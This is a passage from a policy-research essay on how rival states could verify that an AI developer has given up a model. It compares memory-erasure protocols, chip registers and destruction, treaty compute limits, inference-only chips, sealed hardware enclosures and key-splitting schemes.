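*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) turns this into protocols with precise limits on an attacker's chance of success. The device first fills its memory, either with random data from the verifier or with labels it computes itself. Then, over many rounds, the verifier names a random block and the device has to return it within a fixed time. A helper may talk to the device between rounds, but it is too far away to receive a question and return an answer before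 the deadline. Even at the speed of light, a signal can travel at most 150 metres and back in a microsecond.

In one of the paper's examples, a device with 100 kilobytes of memory keeps at least 6 kilobytes of malicious code. It can then answer at most about 94 percent of the possible questions, so its chance of passing 112 rounds is at most about one in a thousand (0.94¹¹² ≈ 0.001). This assumes that the attacker doesn't guess at labels, and the paper gives weaker limits for attackers who may.

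### What happened on real devices

Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) made the first direct comparison of these methods in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*. They ran seven protocols with six versions of the hash function on three small Texas Instruments microcontrollers, of the kind found in household and industrial gadgets. A laptop about a metre away acted as the verifier and communicated by Bluetooth.

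The table gives the total time in seconds, including the check, with the fastest hash function for each chip. The CC2652 is the fastest of the three chips. Bursuc and colleagues designed three protocols, and the table includes the one that sends random data and the faster of the two that use labels. All three ran for 71 rounds, enough to show that the device had overwritten 90 percent of the memory in question, with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of error.

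| Protocol | 8 KB on CC2652 | 2 KB on FR5994 | 2 KB on F5529 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Perito and Tsudik | 23.2 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Dziembowski and colleagues | 1.9 | 3.2 | 10.0 |
| Bursuc and colleagues, random data | 29.7 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Bursuc and colleagues, labels | 7.2 | 9.3 | 18.3 |

No protocol was best on every chip. Sending random data worked well on the two slower chips, where computation took a long time. On the CC2652, which had more memory to fill and a more elaborate version of Bluetooth, communication took most of the time, so computing labels worked better. The choice of hash function also mattered a great deal. With the slowest one, a label-based protocol took 223 seconds to erase 2 kilobytes on the FR5994.

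Faster protocols sometimes gave weaker guarantees. The fastest on the CC2652, by Karvelas and Kiayias, took 1.3 seconds but guaranteed the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. Karame and Li (2015), in *Secure erasure and code update in legacy sensors*, aimed to use less time and energy than earlier methods, but in this comparison their protocol took almost exactly as long as Perito and Tsudik's.

The experiment measured speed and did not show that any device was completely clean. Each program erased a fixed area of 2 to 8 kilobytes, although the CC2652 has 440 kilobytes. When Gil-Pons and colleagues tried to erase more, they risked overwriting memory the program needed to run. They say the software would have to be adapted to each device before practical use.

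### What would change on an AI server

Nobody appears to have published a test of any of these protocols on an AI accelerator, the kind of chip that trains and runs large models. Some of the difficulties would be smaller than on a sensor. A server might have eight accelerators with 192 gigabytes of memory each, plus 2 terabytes of ordinary memory and 30 terabytes of flash storage, for a total of about 33.5 terabytes. A line that carries 100 gigabits per second could fill all of it with random data in about 45 minutes.

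Random checks would also work well because models are so large. A trillion-parameter model compressed to 500 gigabytes would take up about 1.5 percent of this server, so a server that kept it would pass a check of 500 random blocks only about once in 2,000 attempts. Splitting the file among a thousand such servers wouldn't help a cheat if the verifier checked 500 blocks on each, because the chance that every check missed would be about the same.

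If the verifier preferred to send a short message, the choice of protocol would matter far more than it did on the microcontrollers. The work in Dziembowski and colleagues' protocol grows with the square of the memory. A rough extrapolation from the CC2652's results suggests that filling a single 192-gigabyte accelerator would take about 30 million years at the microcontroller's speed, or 30 years on a chip a million times faster. The work in Bursuc and colleagues' faster label protocol grows only in proportion to the memory, so by the same method it would take about five months at the microcontroller's speed, or 14 seconds on the faster chip.

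The harder problem is knowing how much memory there is. Flash drives contain more storage than they make available to the computer, since they need spare blocks to replace worn ones and to reorganise data. A reserve of 7 percent is common, which on 30 terabytes is 2.1 terabytes, enough for the full, uncompressed model. The computer normally can't reach this reserve, but a cheat who modified the drive's internal software might be able to. The verifier could then fill all 30 visible terabytes with random data, read every bit back correctly, and still miss a copy hidden in the reserve.

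*Security of IoT Device* (2022), a study of what remains on flash memory after deletion, describes reading every physical block as the most reliable check but rejects it as far too slow and expensive. Bursuc and colleagues caution that their protocols are not data-erasure tools, because a forensic laboratory might still recover data from the hardware.

Accelerator memory is easier to clear because it loses its contents soon after the power goes off. Inspectors who can visit the server may therefore not need a cryptographic protocol for it. They could cut the power, wait, and shred the flash drives, which cost far less than the accelerators. An erasure proof would be most valuable for storage that keeps data without power, which is also where hidden capacity does the most damage.

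Every part of the server also has to be full at the same time. Otherwise the developer could keep the file on the flash drives while the verifier tested the accelerators, then move it to the accelerators while the verifier tested the drives. The same trick would work between servers, so a developer with 10,000 machines would have to fill them all at once or cut the connections between them. Perito and Tsudik sketched an extension of their protocol to groups of devices, but they had sensors in mind, not data centres.

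Timed questions are not much use against a helper in the same building, because a signal takes only about 67 nanoseconds to travel 10 metres and back at the speed of light, and an accelerator usually needs longer than that to read its own memory. Inspectors can physically isolate a server much more easily than a wireless sensor, because they can unplug its cables. They would then have to check for hidden connections and make sure that the program that receives and returns the random data is genuine. On Perito and Tsudik's sensor, that program could sit in read-only memory, but a server runs software on many components, often from suppliers that the verifier has no reason to trust.

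### Erasing a device and erasing information

If engineers solve all of these problems and the server passes, the verifier knows that at one moment this machine held the random data and had no room for the model. That supports the developer's claim that it destroyed this copy, but not its claims that no other copy exists and that it cannot rebuild the capability.

Bursuc and colleagues' security proof covers only what remains on the device. In their model, the outside helper has unlimited memory and all the information the device has, so it could keep a complete copy of the device's old contents throughout the protocol without invalidating the proof. A developer could pass the test without cheating while an accomplice in another country held the weights, ready to send them back afterward.

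Stronger cryptography cannot prove that the last copy of an ordinary file is gone. The verifier would have to apply the protocol at the same moment to every device that might hold a copy, including devices the developer had not declared. A company that pays thieves to delete stolen files has the same problem, because the thieves could wipe one server completely and keep the files on another. The main exception is certified deletion, a quantum method that requires the data to be specially prepared from the start.

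Erasing declared machines can still reduce a rival's suspicion a little. Suppose the rival sees a 30 percent chance that a developer has a hidden copy, and that one in ten developers with a hidden copy keeps it only on the machines offered for erasure. Erasing those machines lowers the chance that a hidden copy survives to 27 percent. But a developer that knows which machines the verifier will test has no reason to leave its only spare there, so the reduction may come mostly from forgotten backups and careless cheats.

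### Where erasure proofs are still useful

The sceptical argument is about hidden copies, so erasure proofs are still useful on machines that everyone knows about. A server may change hands, or move from secret work to work that inspectors are allowed to monitor. Trujillo-Rasua points out that erasing the server at that point protects the previous owner's data and assures the new owner that no malicious software is left behind. Neither owner needs to know whether the data exists elsewhere.

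Inspectors could also use erasure proofs on their own equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest that rival states could check each other's claims about AI work on small groups of computers that both sides physically secure. A developer would be reluctant to load its secrets onto such a machine if some might stay there after the inspection. If both sides watched the machine being built and knew how much memory it had, they would avoid much of the problem of hidden capacity, and they could erase the machine before and after each use.

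Clearing known machines also makes later inspections more informative. Without proof of erasure, a developer whose model turned up on a declared server could claim that someone had overlooked an old backup. But if the server had passed a reliable erasure test in March and inspectors found the model there in June, someone must have put it back after the test, and the developer would have to explain where it came from.

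## The case for giving up chips instead of files

Some researchers want actors to give up AI chips instead of files, because a developer that passes an erasure test may still have a copy elsewhere. Nobody can copy a chip, and model weights are useless without hardware to run them. This approach works much better against training new models than against running existing ones, because training takes a vast number of chips while running a finished model takes only a few.

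### Why chips can be counted

The most advanced AI chips depend on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes them. The Berkeley professors Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday write in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. The machine's mirrors also come from a single supplier, the German firm Zeiss. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes further dependencies, including specialised design software, silicon wafers and the light-sensitive coatings for which several Japanese firms are important suppliers.

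With so few suppliers, inspectors can check one company's figures against another's. An AI chip has stacks of fast memory beside its processor, joined to it by a process called advanced packaging. *Measured from the feed* (2026) cites an estimate that four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 90 percent of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025. They used only about 12 percent of the capacity for making advanced processors, which also go into phones and many other products. Memory and packaging records are therefore a better guide to the number of AI chips than the output of processor factories.

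Suppose each chip of a certain type needs eight memory stacks, and memory makers have sold 8 million stacks for it. Then at most one million of these chips can exist. If the designer's ledger lists only 950,000, someone has to explain what happened to the other 400,000 stacks, enough for 50,000 chips. Some may be in a warehouse and others may have failed their tests, but inspectors can check. Files can't be checked this way, because copying one leaves no such gap in anyone's records.

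Chips are also expensive. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the price of 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips at about $500,000, or $31,250 each. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Fithian argues in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that such expensive goods leave long paper trails, since a business that hides a $10 million purchase from the tax authorities loses large deductions. This is a good argument about companies, but a weaker one about armies and intelligence agencies because they don't file tax returns.

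### From registration to destruction

A verified surrender would start with a register of every chip, its owner and its location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where chips are, who has access to them and what they are being used for. The paper is about American export controls and covers methods that governments could introduce within about a year, but Avellar and Grunewald think the methods could also help monitor international agreements.

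Scher and colleagues argue for registering old chips as well as new ones. Registering only new chips would be simpler, and they may soon outnumber the old ones, but old chips could still supply a secret project, which needs a certain number of chips, however small a share of the world's total that is. They also reject a voluntary register because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Their plan combines supply records and mandatory reporting with intelligence gathering, monitoring of electricity use, protection for whistleblowers, and challenge inspections, which a party can demand at a site it suspects.

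The parties would then consolidate the chips in declared sites that inspectors can visit. A large data centre could stay where it is, under its current owner. People with smaller groups of chips might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras, and only four include monitoring devices built into the chips.

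At a declared site, inspectors can test a random sample of the chips, as a verifier does with blocks of memory. If an owner has replaced 5 percent of 20,000 declared chips with dummies, a random sample of 90 has only about a 1 percent chance of containing no dummies.

It is harder to check what working chips are doing. *Article VII* of MIRI's draft treaty lists several methods, such as measuring power, heat and network traffic, or repeating declared work at another facility to see whether the results match. Inspectors could also slow the connections between groups of chips. This would hamper training much more than ordinary use, because thousands of chips constantly exchange updates in a large training run, while a small group running a finished model has little need to communicate with other groups.

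If none of this gives enough assurance, *Article VII* requires the owner to switch the chips off while inspectors continually verify that they stay off. This is much easier to check, because a data centre without power gives off no heat, and inspectors can disconnect and seal its supply without seeing any of the owner's software. But *The Closing Window* (2026) treats switching off as a last resort, because the owner also loses the economic benefits of running models.

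Whether verification is ready depends partly on which of these tasks is meant. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that the United States and China could rely on human inspectors inside AI companies, with access to communications and work logs. Jeremie Harris, whose firm Gladstone AI assessed AI risks for the US government, disagrees. He tells Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that nobody yet has the technology to be confident that China has stopped. Inspectors with enough access could probably tell whether a known company was training a large model, and could certainly tell whether its data centre was off. Harris's doubt is more persuasive for undeclared sites.

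Switching chips off is only a pause, because the owner could expel the inspectors and restart them. To surrender the chips, the owner has to destroy them or exchange them for less dangerous ones. Inspectors would first check the serial numbers against the register and test a sample, since an owner might otherwise hand over broken chips and keep the working ones.

### The limits in MIRI's agreement

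Scher and colleagues would not require states to destroy their chips. Their agreement would let people go on using existing models but restrict the training of new ones. It measures training in FLOP, the number of individual calculations that a training run performs, and sets these limits:

- Training runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring.
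- Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are banned, as is further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a monitored facility.

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the agreement would ban another run of that size.

The 16-chip limit fits the training limits. An H100 can perform 990 trillion calculations per second in a standard number format. A less precise format doubles the speed, but training runs often achieve only about half of what the hardware can do in theory, so the two adjustments roughly cancel out. Sixteen chips can then perform:

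16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

At this rate they reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. Someone with an unmonitored group of chips could do some training without permission, but would reach the banned level very slowly. Separate groups count as one if fast links connect them or they work on the same task. Scher and colleagues also wanted the limit to be high enough to exempt ordinary people, very few of whom own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips.

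A much lower limit would be difficult to enforce. Otto and Koopmanschap (2026) suggest in *Is a pause enforceable?* that every policy that limits training runs may have a breakdown point, a size of run too small for governments to police. If better methods let developers train dangerous models with fewer chips, the limit will have to move down towards that point.

The agreement also leaves a short breakout time, which is the time an actor would need to get from what it is allowed to have to the forbidden capability. A state that openly broke the rules would still have its chips and could quickly begin training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and judge that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure if states dismantled both the existing chips and the industry that makes them. They still prefer inspection because it preserves the use of existing AI and seems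 more politically realistic.

### Replacing training chips with chips that only run models

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on a "hardwired pause". Two of them, Fithian and Holliday, told Nautilus that manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make inference-only chips, which can only run finished models, for instance to answer a question. Owners would phase out their old chips as the new ones arrived, and the pause might last ten years.

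When a model answers a question, data passes through the weights and leaves them unchanged. To train a model, a chip also has to repeatedly work backwards from errors to calculate how every weight should change, then store the new values. According to Holliday, an inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training needs. Manufacturers could also make the chip run only models that have passed safety standards. In one version, they would build an approved model's structure and weights into the circuits.

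Such chips already exist for small models. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) cites reports on the HC1, a chip from the company Taalas with an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 built in. Taalas, which the chipmaker AMD bought in August 2026, claims that the chip produces 17,000 tokens, or fragments of words, per second. A one-trillion-parameter model is 125 times larger, so the HC1 does not show that the design would work for the most capable models.

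Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday explain in Mint that these chips have had limited commercial appeal because customers don't want hardware tied to one model when better ones keep appearing. A pause on new models would remove much of this objection. However, most of today's specialised chips would not qualify. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips for running models on a large scale, but also lists them as alternatives for training the largest ones.

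If the replacement works, inspectors would no longer have to monitor every calculation. A state that expelled them would be left with chips of little use for training, and would need to obtain others before it could build a new model. MIRI's agreement does not offer this protection. But factories would need time to make the replacements, and in the meantime inspectors would have to check that the old chips were not being used for training. Fithian says the tools for these checks are still in development.

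Holliday claims only that inference-only chips could not train new models efficiently, so it matters how much worse they would be at training than ordinary chips. If they were 100 times worse, a state would need 10 million of them to match 100,000 ordinary chips. If they were only five times worse, it would need 500,000, which a country that ran large-scale AI services might well have. Inspectors would therefore have to test the designs thoroughly before manufacturers began production.

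Even a perfect ban on training would not stop models from becoming more capable. Scher and colleagues cite OpenAI's o-series as an early sign that developers can improve results by having a model do more computation when it is used. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against staking most technical and political effort on proving that chips only run permitted models. The alternative, checking that training stays within agreed limits, would let some training continue, though she considers it arguably more demanding.

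The article in Mint lists other difficulties. Countries might not sustain the pause without a complete enough census of existing chips, inspectors would have to monitor chip factories strictly, and companies that already had approved models could become privileged monopolists. The three professors suggest that internationally governed research sites might keep some training chips for declared work.

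Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". The reasons quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, are mainly about why a pause is undesirable. Amodei fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, sees great benefits in the technology, and thinks developers can make it safe. Lifland replies that making it safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Better ways to count chips could weaken the claim that a pause is infeasible, but they would not settle this dispute.

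### What 50,000 missing chips could do

Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Taking 100,000 as the number, that is 400,000 to 600,000 chip-months of work. Suppose that manufacturers have made one million such chips, and inspectors can account for 950,000. If the work divides evenly, the other 50,000 could do it in:

400,000 ÷ 50,000 = 8 months

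600,000 ÷ 50,000 = 12 months

A register that covers 95 percent of all chips would leave enough unregistered chips to train a model of Astra's size within a year. For that training to take at least five years, inspectors would have to reduce the number of unregistered chips to about 6,700, or 0.7 percent of the total. If the world had ten million chips, 6,700 would be less than 0.07 percent, so the register has to cover a larger share of chips as the industry grows.

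The calculation probably overstates the danger, because it assumes that one actor has all the missing chips and can make them work together. If ten unrelated groups had 5,000 chips each, each group would need about seven to ten years. Some missing chips may be clerical errors, and others may be broken. Hidden chips also wear out. If 5 percent failed every year and the owner could not replace them, 50,000 would fall to about 30,000 after ten years. But a cheat that used better training methods could manage with fewer chips than OpenAI needed.

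Nobody has a reliable public count of the AI chips that have left legal channels, but recent experience with export controls shows how difficult they are to track. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based computing firm, diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. In November 2026 the US government responded by requiring data centres to get a licence to rent computing power above a certain threshold to Chinese clients, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026).

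When a state gives up its chips, rentals matter as much as the suspected smuggling. Even after destroying all its own chips, the state could rent someone else's, so the register needs to cover users as well as owners.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, partly because the grey market is growing faster than the system meant to contain it. An agreement might curb smuggling better than export controls do, because the government of the buyer's country would have promised to help catch smugglers. If that government is the one cheating, inspectors would have to find the hidden chips without its help.

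A site big enough to train a leading model would be difficult to hide because it needs so much electricity. A modern AI chip draws roughly 1 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. At 1.5 kilowatts each, 50,000 chips need 75 megawatts, about as much as 60,000 American homes. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* points out that even a data centre inside a mountain needs power lines, which are almost always above ground, and that burying them would be hard to conceal. It concludes that states could quite possibly find and monitor every relevant data centre as long as a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips to train.

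This is a judgement by advocates of a shutdown, not a measured detection rate. It is plausible for very large sites, but the evidence gets weaker as sites get smaller. A thousand chips draw about 1.5 megawatts, no more than a hospital might use, and 16 chips draw less than one fast charger for electric cars.

The 90 percent detection rate in the earlier example of thorough accounting is hard to imagine for a file on a portable drive but much more credible for a site that consumes 75 megawatts.

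### Why a kept model can still run

Suppose a developer has given up almost all its chips but has secretly kept a model with one trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 640 gigabytes, and the model needs two servers. Nvidia's newer B200 has more than twice as much memory, so one eight-chip server is enough. One working copy therefore needs between 8 and 16 chips, although training the model may have taken 100,000.

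Two H100 servers contain 16 chips, the largest group that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. A state could stay within that limit and still run a model it claimed to have deleted. Scher and colleagues chose the limit to prevent training. They stress that the world has to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because controls on running one would have to be more invasive.

The table applies Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra to different numbers of hidden chips, assuming 16 chips for each copy of the kept model.

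| Hidden chips | Electricity needed | Time to train a model like Astra | Copies of the kept model that could run |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 4–6 months | 6,250 |
| 50,000 | 75 MW | 8–12 months | 3,125 |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 3–5 years | 625 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 33–50 years | 62 |
| 16 | 24 kW | over 2,000 years | 1 |

With 1,000 hidden chips, an actor could not realistically train a leading model, but it could run dozens of copies of one it already has. How much that matters depends on what makes the model dangerous. A state that wanted AI to do the work of a large part of its population would need many thousands of copies, so it would lose that ability if it gave up its chips. A group that wanted instructions for making a pathogen might need only a few answers from one copy, so giving up chips does almost nothing to reduce that danger.

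Running a large model may also become easier. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) argues that ordinary consumer machines and workstations can run inference, though its first author has applied for patents on parts of the system it proposes. *HyPAIC* (2026) presents a personal computer that would use fast flash memory to run trillion-parameter models. Most devices are still far less capable. For phones and similar hardware, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* recommends models of at most 4 billion parameters. But if personal computers become powerful enough, a register that covers only data centres will miss machines that could run a model the actor has kept.

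### Whether destroying chips binds the actor

Destroying chips in front of inspectors lets a rival observe the act, provided that the inspectors have tested the chips first. The rival can tell whether all the chips were destroyed only if the register is complete, including its record of rented chips. The rival should also check how much usable computing power the actor has left, since the actor may destroy only old chips that it was about to replace.

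Nobody can reassemble a shredded chip, but the actor may be able to buy a replacement. At the price given by Scher and colleagues, 100,000 new H100s would cost about $3.1 billion, excluding buildings and power supply. A large state or technology company could pay that. Giving up chips is therefore hard to reverse only if manufacturers refuse to sell the actor more and it cannot make its own.

Both conditions could hold for several years. According to *Measured from the feed*, more packaging and memory capacity would require new factories that take years to build. Fithian thinks China has come closest to a complete domestic supply chain but still needs foreign components. Chinese firms have made some progress, though. The Korea Times reports that, according to Alibaba's chief executive, the company is training its next generation of Qwen models on its own chips. For a country in this position,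 destroying chips is a weaker commitment unless inspectors also monitor its factories.

A cheat also has to pay for the chips it keeps back. A hidden stock of 50,000 H100s costs about $1.6 billion, whereas a spare copy of the weights costs almost nothing. A state that already owns the chips has spent that money, but it still gives up whatever it could have earned by using or selling them openly. A cheat would also need people to run the hidden site. If 200 people knew about it, and each had a 2 percent chance of talking in a given year, as assumed earlier, there would be a 98 percent chance that at least one would talk within a year. Real secret programmes have employed more people than that without being exposed, so the assumption that each person decides independently is probably too optimistic.

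Even a cost of $1.6 billion might not deter a government that expected a secret model to decide a war. Deterrence would have to come mostly from the risk of discovery, which is high only for projects that need large sites. A cheat that only wants to run its old model needs at most 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 and use so little electricity that inspectors would probably never notice them.

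## The case for making a model uncopyable before it is surrendered

Counting chips does little to stop a developer that has secretly kept a model and needs only 16 chips to run it. Another approach is to make sure the model's weights are never in a form that someone could copy and use. The developer then can't keep a secret copy, so the verifier doesn't need to search for one. This protection has to be in place before the surrender, and usually before training, because someone may have copied the weights if they were readable for even an hour.

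*Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) illustrates the idea with a locked safe. Someone who borrows a safe without its key and returns it unopened has given up any chance of seeing what is inside. But someone who borrows an encrypted file can return it and keep a copy, then read the copy if the key ever leaks. Researchers have tried to prevent this by sealing the key inside hardware, dividing it among several people, and writing the information into quantum states that nobody can copy.

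### Sealing the weights inside hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a chip that keeps data secret even from the machine's owner. It can also produce a digitally signed record of which program it is running. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stronger version for AI agreements. Each AI chip and its memory would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that controls everything going in and out. This processor would encrypt a model's weights before they left, so that only certain other sealed chips could decrypt and run them.

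The developer could then store the encrypted file anywhere, since it is useless without the key. A typical key has 256 bits, which allows about 10⁷⁷ possibilities, far too many to try. To surrender the model, the developer would destroy the key, which would make every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including forgotten backups and stolen copies.

But a key is even easier to copy than a model. A 256-bit key is 64 characters long in hexadecimal and fits on a slip of paper. Destroying the key therefore proves something only if it has never left the sealed chips. The chips would have to generate it themselves and never reveal it, even to the developer.

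In ordinary commercial use, a developer that rents machines may use a trusted execution environment to hide its model from the cloud company, but the developer chooses the software and could choose a program that writes out the weights unencrypted. When a developer surrenders a model, it is the party under suspicion, so its rival would also have to approve the software. Petrie and colleagues would make the software open source and require an agreed number of parties to sign every update. For example, an update might need signatures from any five of seven states.

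### From the first training step to the last key

An unsealed copy could arise at any stage in the model's life, so the seal has to hold from the factory onward.

| Stage | How an unsealed copy could arise | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chips | A supplier adds a back door | Inspect factories and finished chips |
| Starting to train | The developer loads weights it already has elsewhere | Trace the weights back to their random starting values |
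| Training | Chips exchange data and save intermediate versions | Encrypt every connection and saved version |
| Testing | Engineers extract the weights to study them | Run the tests inside the enclosure |
| Deployment | An ordinary server receives the weights | Use keys that work only in registered chips |
| Repair and backup | Someone removes a faulty chip or keeps a spare key | Examine faulty chips and keep spare keys in sealed devices |
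| Surrender | A running chip still holds decrypted weights | Destroy all keys and cut the power |

When a training run begins, the weights are random numbers and contain no capability. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each secure processor could record how much computation went into an intermediate result and pass the record on with it. Anyone checking the finished model could then trace these records back to the random starting values. Petrie and colleagues propose this mainly to measure the size of training runs, but a rival could use the same records to confirm that the developer did not load an existing model from outside.

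The records would not stop the developer from repeating the whole run on unsealed chips with the same data and code. But that would take as much computing power as the original run, so inspectors who count chips might catch it.

Backups protect the model from accidents but make it harder to surrender. A false alarm or a flat battery could make an enclosure wipe its secrets, so a developer that has spent a billion dollars on training will want spare keys, each of which must later be destroyed. The developer could keep the spares in other sealed devices, but the verifier would need a complete list of those devices, kept from the day the chips generated the first key.

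The enclosure also makes testing harder. Engineers examine a model's internal calculations to find faults, and researchers study them for signs of dangerous behaviour. They could continue much of this work with approved tools that run inside the enclosure and release only the results. But a tool that releases too much could gradually leak the weights, so the rival would also want to approve the tools, which some developers might find harder to accept than surrendering the model.

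### How strong the seal has to be

Nvidia's AI chips have offered a form of trusted execution environment since the H100, and Baker and colleagues note that some versions of such features are already common. But they think using them to verify international agreements poses unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, partly because states may not trust the chips' suppliers. Nobody yet has a good way to scan a finished chip to confirm that it matches its published design. Insecure chips might also have to be replaced. Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken several commercial trusted execution environments.

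Petrie and colleagues' enclosure is meant to prevent such physical attacks. Manufacturers have protected small cryptographic processors this way for more than 20 years, and IBM and Private Machines sell devices with the highest rating under the American standard. In one common design, a fine wire mesh surrounds the device. Drilling through the mesh changes its electrical resistance, and the device then wipes its secrets. On an AI chip, tampering would also blow thousands of microscopic fuses, permanently disabling the chip.

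AI chips give off much more heat than these small processors. Petrie and colleagues calculate that a 700-watt chip cooled through 2 centimetres of copper would be 42°C hotter than the outside of the enclosure. That is tolerable, but doubling the power over the same area would double the difference to 84°C. They were confident in 2024 that some version of their design was feasible and expected the research to take several years. They did not know whether a state could break the best enclosures or what each break would cost.

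A high cost per break protects a secret less well than it protects the chips themselves. Suppose an attack on an enclosure works once in 1,000 attempts and ruins the chip the rest of the time. At the H100 price used earlier, $31,250 per chip, one success costs about $31 million on average. A state that wanted to free 10,000 chips from their restrictions would have to spend over $300 billion, so the enclosure would protect the chips very well. But a state that wanted the model's key would need only one success, and $31 million is cheap compared with training a leading model.

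The ruined chips might reveal the cheating. However, if 5 percent of chips fail every year, an owner of 20,000 would normally lose 1,000 a year, and could blame ordinary faults for the ruined chips too. Inspectors would therefore have to collect failed chips and examine them for signs of tampering.

The designers could also give each chip a key to only part of the model. If one working copy is spread over 16 chips, the cheat needs 16 successful attacks, and the expected cost rises to about $500 million.

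### Dividing a secret so that one honest person is enough

The cryptocurrency Zcash shows how far division can go. It lets people prove that a payment is valid without revealing who paid whom or how much. The proofs rely on public numbers that Zcash's designers had to calculate from a secret. Anyone who learned the secret could have created counterfeit coins undetected, so the designers needed a way to produce the numbers without anyone knowing the secret.

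In October 2016, six people in different places held a ceremony to create a public value from a secret number that none of them would know. Each chose a random number, used it in a shared calculation, and then had to destroy it. In a simplified version, the first person chooses *a* and passes on *g*ᵃ, where *g* is a publicly known value in a mathematical system where powers are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The second person chooses *b* and raises the result to that power, which gives *g*ᵃᵇ. After six turns, the public result depends on the product of all six numbers, which nobody has ever calculated. A cheat would need every participant's number to find it.

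The ceremony was therefore safe if just one person destroyed their number. If each of the six would independently cheat with a probability of 30 percent, the chance that all of them cheat is:

0.3⁶ ≈ 0.0007, or about 0.07 percent

Zcash held a larger ceremony in 2018, and 87 people contributed to its first stage. The chance that all of them cheated independently is negligible, but a single failure could compromise everyone at once. If there were a 1 percent chance that a hidden fault in shared software exposed every number, the total risk would be about 1 percent, however many people took part.

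The 2016 ceremony had another weakness that would have allowed counterfeiting even if all six participants had destroyed their numbers. In March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, found an error in the underlying mathematics. The ceremony's public record contained extra numbers that someone could have used to counterfeit coins without the secret. The company fixed the error that October, disclosed it the following February, and said it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

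A developer and its rivals could divide the key to a sealed model in a similar way. Each party would contribute a random string, and the strings would be combined into a key that nobody could learn anything about if they were missing even one. A rival would not have to trust anyone else to carry out the surrender, because once it destroyed its own string, nobody could reconstruct the key unless a chip still held all of it.

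The rival could also destroy its string too early, or refuse to let the developer use the model. Few developers would give a competitor that power without something in return. Two rivals might accept it if each held part of the key to the other's model, so that either could retaliate.

A model's key also needs protection for much longer than the Zcash secret did. Nobody had a legitimate use for that secret, so the participants could destroy their numbers as soon as the ceremony was over. But a developer needs its key every time it starts another server, so the parties would have to keep combining their strings inside a sealed chip, perhaps for years, and each time the chip would hold the complete key.

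The parties could instead divide the weights themselves. The developer could mask every number in the file with a random one and give the list of random numbers to its rival. Neither could read the model alone, and either could make it unreadable by destroying its part. This works while the model is in storage, but to run the model, a chip normally has to multiply the real weights by the user's data. Cryptographers can calculate with masked numbers without unmasking them, but their methods are still far too slow for everyday use of the largest models.

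A faster method would be to give each party half of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation. Every question would go through the developer's data centre first and then through the rival's. If the rival destroyed its half, the developer would lose the working model, but it could train new layers to replace the missing ones, probably for much less than the cost of starting again. The parties would also have to keep the halves separate from the start of training, because otherwise someone could copy the whole model before they divided it.

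### Deletion with quantum states

Broadbent and Islam's scheme provides evidence that a recipient can no longer read what it received, which is impossible with an ordinary file. It uses qubits, the basic units of quantum information, each of which can be a single photon.

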